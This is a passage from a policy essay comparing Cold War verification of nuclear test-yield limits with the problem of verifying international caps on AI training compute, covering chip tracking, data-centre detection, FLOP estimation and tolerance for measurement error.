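No monitoring network could verify a complete ban with certainty, since some explosions will always be too small to identify with confidence. The Office thought governments might reasonably accept a ban anyway if they judged that its benefits outweighed the value of any undetected tests. They had failed to agree on that judgement in 1963. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Daley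 sees both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate.

### How small a group of chips matters?

To verify an AI cap, inspectors must find the chips, distinguish training from other uses, and then total the FLOP. Chips produce no seismic signal, so inspectors have to look for buildings, power supplies and sales records. But a data centre exists before the training run starts, so inspectors may be able to stop a violation, whereas seismologists can detect a nuclear test only after it has happened.

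The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. One H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format, so sixteen of them perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed, the sixteen chips would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7.3 days. Real training runs are slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 percent of full speed, they would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach the cap of 10^24.

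The two-year figure from Scher and colleagues assumes 8-bit numbers and chips running at half of full speed. At full speed, the time would drop to one year. Knowing only the number of chips and the hours they ran would leave a fivefold range in the possible total computation.

An owner could also combine several small groups of chips. Ten groups of sixteen would reach the cap in six months at the slower speed, if the owner could link them efficiently. To prevent this, the draft limits the memory of an unregistered group to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in sixteen H100s, and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

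### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* describes how data centres become harder to spot as they get smaller. A site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, although the building might cover only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers are rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

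Electricity use gives similar clues. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, though smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. A load of 100 kilowatts is ordinary for a medium-sized business. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its test sample and none of the smaller ones.

The table combines these findings with the estimates by Scher and colleagues. It assumes 16-bit numbers and chips running at 40 percent of full speed.

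| H100-equivalent chips | Chance of finding an undeclared site | FLOP in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 10,000 | Good, if nobody is hiding it | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 100 | Poor | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 16 | Very poor | 2 × 10^23 |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would be comparable to the 150 kt limit in ease of verification, because sites large enough to exceed it within a year are mostly visible. The proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP is closer to a complete test ban, because a hundred chips could exceed it in less than ten months and would be very hard to find. A ban on all training would be even harder to enforce, since one home computer can train a small model.

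Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The paper relies on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Inspectors can also trace where chips went. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the others, but roughly a million might remain unaccounted for. That is far more than anyone would need for a forbidden run, so an inventory of existing chips cannot replace a search for hidden sites.

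New chips are easier to follow because so few companies make them and the parts and tools they require. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, ASML in the Netherlands makes all the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a registered site. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

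Inspectors' work would get harder over time under an AI compute cap, which was not the case for seismologists monitoring nuclear tests. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a 10 kt limit, building a network that could eventually monitor 1 to 2 kt, and lowering the limit once the network had proved reliable. An AI agreement could not always wait for better monitoring. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today will need about 1,000 in two years, and inspectors will have to search for much smaller sites.

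### Telling training from other work

The same chips can train a new model, run a finished one or simulate the climate. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and with how much power and network capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software using records like these identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the customers in those data were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against someone who disguises training as other work.

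Power readings alone are less informative, because a climate simulation can also keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. No published study gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

Inspectors could instead make training physically difficult. With 2025 methods, chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run a finished one. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest requiring slow connections between chips that are supposed only to run existing models. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. This would be less reliable for reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use.

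Inside a known data centre, a ban is easier to enforce than a cap. If no training is allowed, inspectors can rely on connections that are too slow for it or, as a last resort, have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. If training is allowed up to a limit, the connections have to be fast enough for training, and inspectors must find out how much training took place.

### Adding up the FLOP

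Suppose a company declares a training run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a data centre with 1,000 H100s, and power meters show that the chips were busy for ten days. At 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed, the chips would have performed about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The unexplained 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP is more than the draft's cap on post-training, so the company could have secretly trained an existing model beyond the limit. But the declaration could also be true, if the run was badly organised and reached only 23 percent of full speed.

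Inspectors could re-run part of the training. The company would save copies of the model as training proceeds, along with the data and code for each stage. Inspectors would choose some stages at random, repeat them on computers they trust, and check that each leads to the next saved copy.

If the company saved a copy every hour, there would be 240 stages. Suppose it used the chips for secret work during 24 of those hours and invented the records for them. Inspectors who re-ran 12 stages would have about a 73 percent chance of picking at least one false record, and would use only 5 percent as much compute as the whole run. However, chips do not always produce the same result twice, so inspectors must decide how large a difference to allow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to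 pass such a check.

Traffic between chips is another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose network taps, devices that both sides would examine before installation. The taps would copy the data that chips exchange so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that would supply raw evidence of how a cluster was used, but the method does not address undeclared chips.

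The most direct method would be a meter in the chip. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner might tamper with them. One proposed design would scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which would count down an allowance as the chip works. Together they would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have the hardware stop automatically at a FLOP limit, which would enforce the cap as well as measure compliance. They acknowledge that such hardware is not ready.

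### Which methods are ready?

Recent reviews broadly agree that people can do some of this work now and that the automated methods need much more development.

| Method | What it helps with | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and tracking of new chips | Finding chips | Feasible now, but misses chips already hidden |
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Identifying and totalling | Nuclear inspectors use them routinely |
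| Cloud companies' records | Identifying and totalling | Usable now where companies cooperate |
| Power and network sensors | All three tasks | Rough results now, unproven against deception |
| Re-running samples | Totalling | Needs research and trusted computers |
| Meters on chips | Totalling | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | All three tasks | Available now, but effectiveness unclear |

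Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could provide some assurance with little preparation. The level of assurance depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

The two 2026 reviews disagree about the main weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the tools a treaty would need most, such as meters on chips and cryptographic proof of training, are among the least mature. *How to Catch a GPU* considers known data centres more manageable and expects the search for hidden ones to fail first. The reviews differ largely because they make different assumptions. *How to Catch a GPU* assumes that inspectors have constant access to every registered site and can have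 the power cut if they are not satisfied. Immature technology then matters less, but governments must accept far more intrusion.

More recent work does not suggest that the gap has closed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still describes the available methods as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

### Does better monitoring expose more secrets?

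The Norwegian seismometers could record a Soviet test without anyone entering the Soviet Union. Inspectors need information from inside the data centre to add up the FLOP in a training run, and that information may also reveal things its owner has good reason to hide.

Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach because it can expose sensitive information. He gives the example of a pact requiring the United States and China to declare and monitor all training runs above a set amount of compute. The pact would not cap those runs, but inspectors would need to take much the same measurements as they would for a cap. Records of chip use could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of brief compliance reports might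 reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

AI makes such inferences easier, and a rival could store the records and analyse them later with better tools. Daley expects a government that fears this to release less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which makes the first government more worried about spying. He cites decoupling as an earlier case. The technique was real, but opponents of a test ban could call the ban unverifiable by choosing the assumptions that made decoupling look easiest.

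Some earlier proposals offer partial answers. Baker and colleagues propose analysing the data confidentially on small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure, so inspectors would not need to take models or code away. Scher and colleagues' draft forbids inspectors from removing data from training sites and allows less physical access at sensitive ones. These safeguards should help prevent theft, but they do less to limit what a rival could learn from the timing and size of declared runs. Rivals can already learn some of this from satellites and public records.

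As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". The monitoring equipment should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected country should be able to check what the equipment collected and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. He also wants both sides to test the equipment together before they settle their negotiating positions.

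Better technology does not always require more access, since improvements in seismology let scientists learn more about Soviet tests from outside the country. Daley accepts this but adds that better analysis also lets inspectors learn more from whatever data they receive. His argument is strongest for a low cap, which makes the activities of many more sites relevant. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a data centre with 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would need eight years to break the limit, so inspectors could largely ignore what it was doing. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would need 29 days, so inspectors would have to know what it was running.

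## How should compliance be judged when the measurement is uncertain?

In 1965 the United States set off an 80 kt nuclear device, code-named Longshot, under an Alaskan island. The formula that American seismologists used for tests in Nevada put the yield at 300 kt. Van der Vink and Paine cite the case as early evidence that the formula did not work everywhere. If the Soviet Union had fired the same device under the 150 kt limit, the formula would have put a legal test at twice the limit.

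### From ground motion to kilotons

Seismologists usually began with P waves, the first waves to reach a distant station, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. They calculated a magnitude

m = log(A / T) + C

where A is the largest ground movement in the first few seconds, T is the length of one cycle of the wave and C corrects for distance. After averaging the magnitudes from many stations, they found the yield Y, in kilotons, from

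m = a + b × log Y + bias correction

The numbers a and b come from explosions of known yield. The United States derived its values from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and kept them secret. Because the formula uses logarithms, the yield estimate is sensitive to small errors in the magnitude. If b is 0.8, close to the values in unclassified studies, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

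Some of the error is random. Small irregularities in the Earth focus or scatter the seismic waves, and some explosions pass more of their energy into the rock than others. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, stations recording the same explosion typically differed by 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, and correcting for the geology under each station cut this to 0.1 to 0.15. Averaging readings from many stations reduces the error further.

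Bias pushes every reading in the same direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits the wave strongly, so a bomb fired there produces a larger reading than the same bomb in Nevada. Seismologists compared P waves with surface waves, which mostly miss the hot rock, and estimated the difference at 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units. With a difference of 0.35 and b = 0.8, a 150 kt Soviet test would read as about 410 kt on the uncorrected Nevada formula.

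Measuring several kinds of wave reduces the random error. If n independent methods each have a factor of uncertainty K, the factor for all of them together is

F = K^(1/√n)

If three methods of estimating yield have independent errors and are each uncertain by a factor of 2, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Bias can be corrected by calibration, in which the testing country reveals the true yield of an explosion that the other side has already recorded.

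To make yield measurements more accurate, the 1974 protocol required each country to hand over the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the Senate held up partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The exchange did not take place until June 1988, so until then the United States lacked data that would have improved its measurements. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, which opposes the treaty, counters that Moscow could have supplied false yields, which would have made its later tests look smaller than they were.

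### The charge of "likely" violations

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force office that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above 150 kt. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the office's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the office's estimates needed a bias correction. But according to van der Vink and Paine, the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

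If b is 0.8 and only half of the 0.35 correction is applied, a test of exactly 150 kt would be estimated at about 250 kt. The panel's caution made it less likely that an illegal test would pass unnoticed and more likely that a legal one would look illegal.

In March 1983 President Reagan said there was "every reason to believe" that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty many times. In his report to Congress the following January, he acknowledged ambiguities in the evidence but still called several tests "likely" violations. His administration repeated the charge for years. The Bush administration softened it in 1990, writing only that "past evidence suggested" that some tests had exceeded the limit.

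Van der Vink and Paine argue that the charges arose because the correction was too small. They were not neutral, since they thought the administration was using doubts about verification to delay a complete test ban. Van der Vink had also directed the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 study, so the two works are not independent sources.

### The case for Soviet cheating

The best argument for the administration's position compared tests at the same site, so it did not depend on the size of the bias. Waves from two such tests pass through much the same rock, so any bias affects both equally and the ratio of their estimated yields should be reliable. *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* found that Soviet tests at the Shagan River site in Kazakhstan were about twice as powerful after 1978 as between 1976 and 1978. If the early tests were near the 150 kt limit, the later ones were near 300 kt. For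 the later ones to be legal, the Soviet Union would have had to spend more than two years testing at no more than half the permitted yield, which the paper argued was implausible.

The paper counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be substantially above the limit. According to the paper, the Soviet Union also had a motive to exceed it, because it was deploying new missiles with warheads in the megaton range. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that some tests had seemed to reach 400 kt by the criteria in use when the treaty was signed.

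*Test ban compliance*, a 1987 article in *Science*, also judged that distant seismic stations could not estimate yields accurately enough for effective verification. Robert Barker of the Defense Department told senators that year that most Soviet missile warheads now yielded around 500 kt, so illegal tests at 300 to 450 kt would be militarily useful.

Agnew's figure is weak evidence, because a legal 150 kt test in Kazakhstan would have measured about 400 kt without a bias correction. The doubling is harder to dismiss. It shows that Soviet yields rose, but the conclusion that they rose past 150 kt depends on a guess about what Soviet planners would have done before 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that yields at the site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and mentioned a suggestion that Moscow had moved its larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan.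 The Soviet Union also offered to let American scientists calibrate the Kazakh site, which counts in its favour because calibration would have improved the estimates of past tests and so might have exposed any earlier cheating.

### What the 1988 assessment found

The Office looked at the whole record instead of the most suspicious tests. Of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, about 10 had central estimates above the 150 kt limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many had estimates above the limit. This is to be expected if both countries tested up to the limit, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kt will have estimates above it.

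The seismologist Lynn Sykes and his colleagues estimated the yields of the six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986, using a bias correction of 0.35.

| Date of test | Yield from P waves (kt) | Yield with surface waves included, where available (kt) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | 150 |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | 158 |
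| 14 July 1984 | 140 | 140 |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | 140 |

The largest yield estimate fell by 15 kt when the seismologists added a second kind of wave to the analysis, and the six estimates in the last column average almost exactly 150 kt. But the bias correction largely determines the overall level of these estimates, so the table can't prove that the correction was right.

Statistical studies at the Livermore weapons laboratory found that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150 kt limit. That finding deserves extra weight because Livermore designed warheads and had little reason to support a test ban. In *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a 1988 talk, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council called the charge of likely Soviet violations "demonstrably false". He based this on the Office's study, which supports only the weaker claim that the evidence favoured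 Soviet compliance but couldn't rule out that one or two tests had somewhat exceeded the limit.

The administration's reasoning was weaker than its best evidence. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Congress that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". But imprecise measurement makes both compliance and cheating harder to establish, without making cheating more likely.

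### What a factor of 2 allows

Barker told senators that the true yield of a Soviet test measured at 150 kt could, "with 95 percent probability", be double that figure or half of it. The 95 percent refers to the whole range from 75 to 300 kt, though a listener could easily take it to mean that a 300 kt test would probably pass as legal. A 300 kt test has only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 kt or less, and the chance of this happening with two such tests is 1 in 1,600.

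A cautious cheat would exceed the limit by less. Suppose a country fires a 200 kt device and the other side's estimates have a factor of uncertainty of 2 and no bias. The errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the factor of 2 corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. One standard deviation is therefore

ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.354

For the test to look legal, the estimate has to come out at three-quarters of the true yield or less. That is

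ln(150 / 200) / 0.354 ≈ −0.81

or 0.81 standard deviations below the true value, which happens about 21 percent of the time. A single 200 kt test therefore reads 150 kt or less about one time in five. The chance that five such tests all do so is

0.21^5 ≈ 0.0004

or about 4 in 10,000. The error is also as likely to make a test look bigger as smaller. Each 200 kt test has a 13 percent chance of reading above 300 kt, so the chance that at least one of the five does is nearly half. The tester can't know beforehand which way the error will go. For this reason the Office of Technology Assessment warned against treating the range of uncertainty as a range in which a country could safely cheat.

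Repetition was a strong safeguard because weapon designers needed it. Cochran put the average at 5 to 10 tests for each new weapon.

A shared bias breaks this reasoning. The calculation multiplies the five chances together, which is correct only if each error is independent of the others. Suppose the United States had corrected too much for the Kazakh rock, so that every Soviet yield came out a quarter too low. Tests of 200 kt would then centre on 150 kt, and each would have an even chance of reading 150 or less. The chance that all five did so would be

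0.5^5 ≈ 0.03

or 1 in 32, about 80 times higher than before. That is the same record that a country testing at exactly 150 kt would produce if there were no bias. Collecting more readings would only make the monitors surer of the wrong figure.

A country can exploit a measurement bias only if the bias makes its tests look smaller and the country knows about it. The United States corrected its estimates too little, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. This error gave the Soviet Union no extra room to cheat, but it repeatedly produced apparent violations.

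### How far over the limit is an accusation justified?

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the monitors to police with a radar gun. Where the limit is 55 miles per hour, police ignore a reading of 58.7, which corresponds to a test measured at 160 kt, but they issue a ticket for a reading above 65. By the same standard, monitors would need a reading of about 180 to 190 kt to conclude that a violation had probably occurred.

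A higher threshold for accusation means fewer honest countries are wrongly accused, but more illegal tests pass. The table gives the chance that a single test leads to an accusation, assuming the measurements are unbiased.

| Factor of uncertainty | Accuse if the reading is above | 150 kt test | 200 kt test | 300 kt test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 kt | 50% | 79% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 190 kt | 25% | 56% | 90% |
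| 2 | 300 kt | 2.5% | 13% | 50% |
| 1.3 | 190 kt | 4% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

When yield estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, no cutoff works well for judging a single test. A reading of exactly 200 kt is only about 1.4 times as likely to come from a 200 kt test as from a 150 kt one, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of which took place. The average of 20 readings is much more informative. It is uncertain by a factor of about 1.17, which is small enough to distinguish a programme run at 200 kt from one run at 150 kt, provided that calibration has removed the bias.

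The required accuracy also changed. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted an uncertainty factor of 2, because they expected to notice any sustained testing above the limit and thought an isolated illegal test would bring little military advantage. By the late 1980s the American standard was a factor of 1.3. The Office reported that many people thought the government had chosen this figure because it matched the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, the on-site method that the United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept. The Office argued that governments should first decide how much cheating would matter and then choose a measuring system.

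### One or two slight breaches a year

A country could also exceed the limit by accident. Designers can't predict the yield of an experimental device exactly, so one planned at 145 kt might release 160. The Soviet side raised a "mistakes" understanding in the spring of 1974. The two governments discussed it that autumn and again in the spring of 1976, and the resulting understanding became known as the "whoops" clause.

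In the full text, which FAS reproduces, both countries promise to make every effort to comply, but they recognise "technical uncertainties associated with predicting the precise yields" of tests. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year do not count as a violation, but they are still "a cause for concern", and either side can ask for consultations about them. The United States told the Soviet Union that it would review every such breach to check whether it was part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

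The clause covers errors in predicting a yield, not errors in measuring one. If another country measures a 150 kt test at 190 kt, no breach has occurred, but that country has only its measurement to go on. Suppose a country fires six tests a year at exactly 150 kt. On average, three will measure above the limit. A rival that counted those measurements as breaches would conclude that the country had used up its yearly allowance, even though it had made no mistakes.

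The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 10 high estimates for Soviet tests, or less than one a year. Even if every one had been a real breach, the number would have been within this allowance, and most of the excesses in Sykes's table are slight. But the 15 tests in *A Flawed Test Ban Treaty* fell within about six years, or more than two a year, and their apparent yields were well above the limit. The allowance could not settle which count was right, because that depended on the bias correction.

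The negotiators also left "slight" undefined and gave no way to prove that a breach was unintended. A government could plan one test a year at 165 kt and claim that the excess was a mistake. The Office recognised this risk and advised choosing a limit with no especially valuable tests just above it. The risk was tolerable at 150 kt because a designer learns little more from a 165 kt test than from a 150 kt one. A careful designer also had little need of the clause, since a device planned at 136 kt would rarely exceed 150 kt if predictions were good to within 10 percent.

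### How wrong are estimates of training compute?

Seismologists could at least record every large Soviet test, but an outsider estimating a company's training compute often has to infer how many chips it used, how long they ran and how fully they were used.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), an early survey of training runs, compares different methods and reports that most of its estimates should be accurate to within a factor of about two. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts the uncertainty in outside estimates of chip-hours alone at a factor of three.

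If estimates are uncertain by a factor of 2, an estimate of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP means the true figure is probably between 7.5 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^24. The estimate would not show whether the run was legal under a cap of 10^24.

These estimates can also share a bias. Analysts tend to use the same clues, such as chip purchases, prices and the trend in earlier models, so ten analysts who agree may all be wrong in the same direction. Anthropic's December disclosure suggests that this happened, since outsiders had generally guessed too high. The disclosure is a little like releasing a nuclear test's true yield so that analysts can calibrate their estimates. It would be more useful if it gave a figure for each model, because analysts could then work out how large their error was and whether it also affected their estimates for other companies.

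The need for repeated tests made cheating on nuclear limits easier to catch, and that protection is mostly missing in AI. A weapons designer who needed five illegal tests had almost no chance of hiding them all, but an AI developer needs only one illegal run to get a model. If estimates of a run's total compute are unbiased and have a factor-of-2 uncertainty, a run one-third over the cap will look legal about one time in five. This uncertainty matters most for modest excesses, because a run at ten times the cap would stand out clearly as long as inspectors knew it had happened.

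### The Commission's 30 percent

Developers have records that outsiders lack, so their own figures should be much more accurate than outside estimates. The European Commission's guidelines let developers use any estimation method for the AI Act's thresholds if they judge the result accurate within 30 percent of the reported estimate. They must also document their assumptions. The Commission allows this much error partly because a developer may have to make the estimate before training ends.

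One of the Commission's worked examples shows how such an error can arise. A company trained a language model for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed that the chips averaged 50 percent of their top speed, which gives a total of about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 40 percent, the same chip-hours would give 5.3 × 10^23.

Erben and colleagues, in a 2025 study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, suggest checking a declared compute total by calculating it both from the hardware and from the size of the model and its training data. A developer who understated the chips' average speed would then have to explain why the second figure was higher. Both calculations could still give the same wrong total if the developer left the same stage of training out of each.

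Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that, although no standard method of measuring compute existed, the exact method was not critical because the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30 percent error equals little more than two months' growth. The argument works well for a threshold that only has to identify the leading models, because they soon exceed it by a wide margin. Under a cap, however, developers would have reason to stay just below the limit, where a 30 percent error could change whether a run is judged legal.

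The margin would also be easier to abuse than the random error in a seismic reading, because a developer chooses the assumptions behind its own estimate, while a tester couldn't control the direction of the seismic error. If the Commission's rule applied to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a company could report 9.9 × 10^23 for a run that used 1.28 × 10^24. If every company did this, the real cap would be almost 30 percent higher than the written one.

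A cap could count the top of a developer's error range against the limit. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with a 30 percent margin of error would have to stop at a reported 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with a 5 percent margin could continue to about 9.5 × 10^23. Companies would then benefit from measuring accurately instead of from keeping their measurements uncertain.

### How much tolerance does a metered run need?

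A developer can watch a training run's total FLOP rise over days or weeks and end the run at any point, whereas nobody can stop a nuclear explosion that is turning out larger than planned. This largely removes the uncertainty that the 1974 clause was written to address. Under the scaling law given earlier, stopping at 95 percent of the cap would raise the model's loss by only about a quarter of a percent.

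The article on training limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues has no tolerance clause. If a government discovers a run above the limits, it must halt the run and report it to the agreement's technical authority, and the run can resume only with the authority's approval. The article treats a 1 percent excess the same as a hundredfold excess. It also doesn't specify what happens to the model if the run has already finished.

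Accidents would still happen. A program might fail to stop on time, or an engineer might forget to count work repeated after a hardware failure. A late stop matters more on a larger cluster. At 40 percent of full 16-bit speed, 1,000 H100s add about 0.14 percent of a 10^24 cap every hour, but 100,000 of them add 14 percent. Hourly meter readings would be enough for the smaller cluster, but the larger one would need an automatic stop or readings every minute, in which time it would add about 0.24 percent of the cap.

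Exceeding the cap by a few percent would do little harm in itself. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, running 5 percent over the cap gains a developer about as much as 16 days of that progress. But a flat allowance of 5 percent would in effect raise the cap by 5 percent, since every developer would plan to use it.

An overshoot in AI training can also be undone, unlike one in a nuclear test, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. An agreement could require a developer that overshoots to report it within a day, delete the finished model and return to the last copy saved below the limit. A developer that overshot by mistake would lose some computing time, and one that did so deliberately would gain nothing as long as inspectors could confirm the deletion. The parties could reserve consultations, as in the 1974 clause,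 for developers that repeatedly made the same mistake.

None of this helps with an undeclared run, for which inspectors might have only a rough estimate made afterwards. The draft handles this case better than a single cap would, because it also bans any run above 10^22 FLOP that the inspectors did not approve. Suppose they find traces of a secret run and estimate it at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, with a factor of uncertainty of 3. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10^23 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so they can't tell whether the run exceeded the cap. But even the lowest figure is 27 times the threshold for needing approval, so they can still establish a violation.

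## Why did intrusive measurement follow a joint experiment?

Seismic estimates of Soviet test yields were uncertain, so the Reagan administration wanted to measure the tests on site. That meant letting foreign scientists work for weeks beside a nuclear device, and neither government knew how accurate the other's instruments were or what else they might detect. In 1988 the two governments tested their methods on two nuclear explosions, one in each country. They agreed on permanent rules for on-site measurement in 1990.

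### Crushing a cable

CORRTEX, the American version of hydrodynamic measurement, needs a second hole about 10 metres from the one that holds the device. Engineers lower an electrical cable into this second hole and send pulses along it to the far end and back. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, so the pulses return sooner. Their timing shows how fast the shock wave is moving in the first few milliseconds, when the pressure is so high that the rock behaves like a fluid.

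Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, gives a simplified formula for the speed:

D = A × [1 + (R₀ / R)^(3/2)]

where D is the speed of the shock wave, R is its distance from the device, A is a constant for the type of rock, and R₀ is a distance that grows with the cube root of the yield. In granite, A is 2.8 km per second, and R₀ is 20 metres for a 150 kt explosion. Ten metres from the device, the shock wave would therefore travel at about 10.7 km per second. For a 75 kt explosion it would travel at 8.4. Halving the yield lowers the speed by only about a fifth, so the measurement has to be precise.

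The distance between the holes has to be precise too. An analyst uses the speed to work out the ratio R₀/R, multiplies it by the distance to get R₀, and cubes the result to get the yield. Suppose the device is 10 metres from the cable but the analyst believes it is 11 metres away. The estimate will then be too high by a factor of

(11 / 10)³ ≈ 1.33

and a 150 kt explosion will read as 200 kt. This matches the figure that van der Vink and Paine give, an error of about 50 kt for each metre. At a depth of 700 metres, a hole only has to drift very slightly off course to cause it.

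The yield estimate also depends on the type of rock. In wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock, the same formula gives a speed of 11.8 km per second at 10 metres from a 150 kt explosion. An analyst who mistook the tuff for granite would put the yield at about 190 kt.

The analyst must also choose which milliseconds of data to use. For an American test of 62 kt in granite, van der Vink and Paine report that a wide interval gave an average estimate of 110 kt and a narrower one gave 60 kt. The narrower interval was right, but the analysts knew to use it only from experience with similar rock and similar yields. The apparent yield can also change by a factor of three or four if the device sits at one end of the canister, because energy flows toward the other end.

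American officials told Congress that the cable method was "direct", unlike seismology. Lamb saw no scientific basis for the distinction, because both methods infer the yield from the movement of rock. He also noted that American scientists had used the cable in about 100 tests, but had put it in a separate hole from the device only a few times.

### Two explosions in four weeks

The Soviet government suggested trial explosions in April 1987, and Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to hold them at their Washington summit that December. In January 1988, twenty experts from each country visited the other's test site. Drilling began in March. Soviet engineers said they could not drill such deep holes close enough together, so the United States flew its own rig and crew to Kazakhstan in seven C-5 military transport planes.

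At the end of May, the two foreign ministers signed the Joint Verification Experiment agreement in Moscow. The agreement and its annex filled 105 single-spaced pages. Each side could put cables in both holes at each site and take readings from five of its own distant seismic stations. In June, each government gave the other the yields of five of its past tests, which helped to correct the seismic bias.

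The Soviet side had first proposed that each country supply the device exploded at the other's site. The visitors would then have known what yield to expect from their own design and could have checked both methods against it. In the final plan each host used its own device, so the visitors had no such check. Lamb explains that the two governments agreed to treat the cable reading from the device's own hole as the true yield. The experiment therefore could not reveal an error in that reading without other evidence.

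The American device, code-named Kearsarge, exploded in Nevada on 17 August while Soviet scientists measured the explosion with their own cables. The Soviet device exploded in Kazakhstan four weeks later, with American cables beside it.

### An American "violation"

Kearsarge had a planned yield of about 140 kt. The American CORRTEX cables measured between 155 and 163 kt, above the treaty's limit. Soviet seismic stations thousands of kilometres away measured 140 kt, and so did the American seismic network, according to press reports that Lamb cites. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'".

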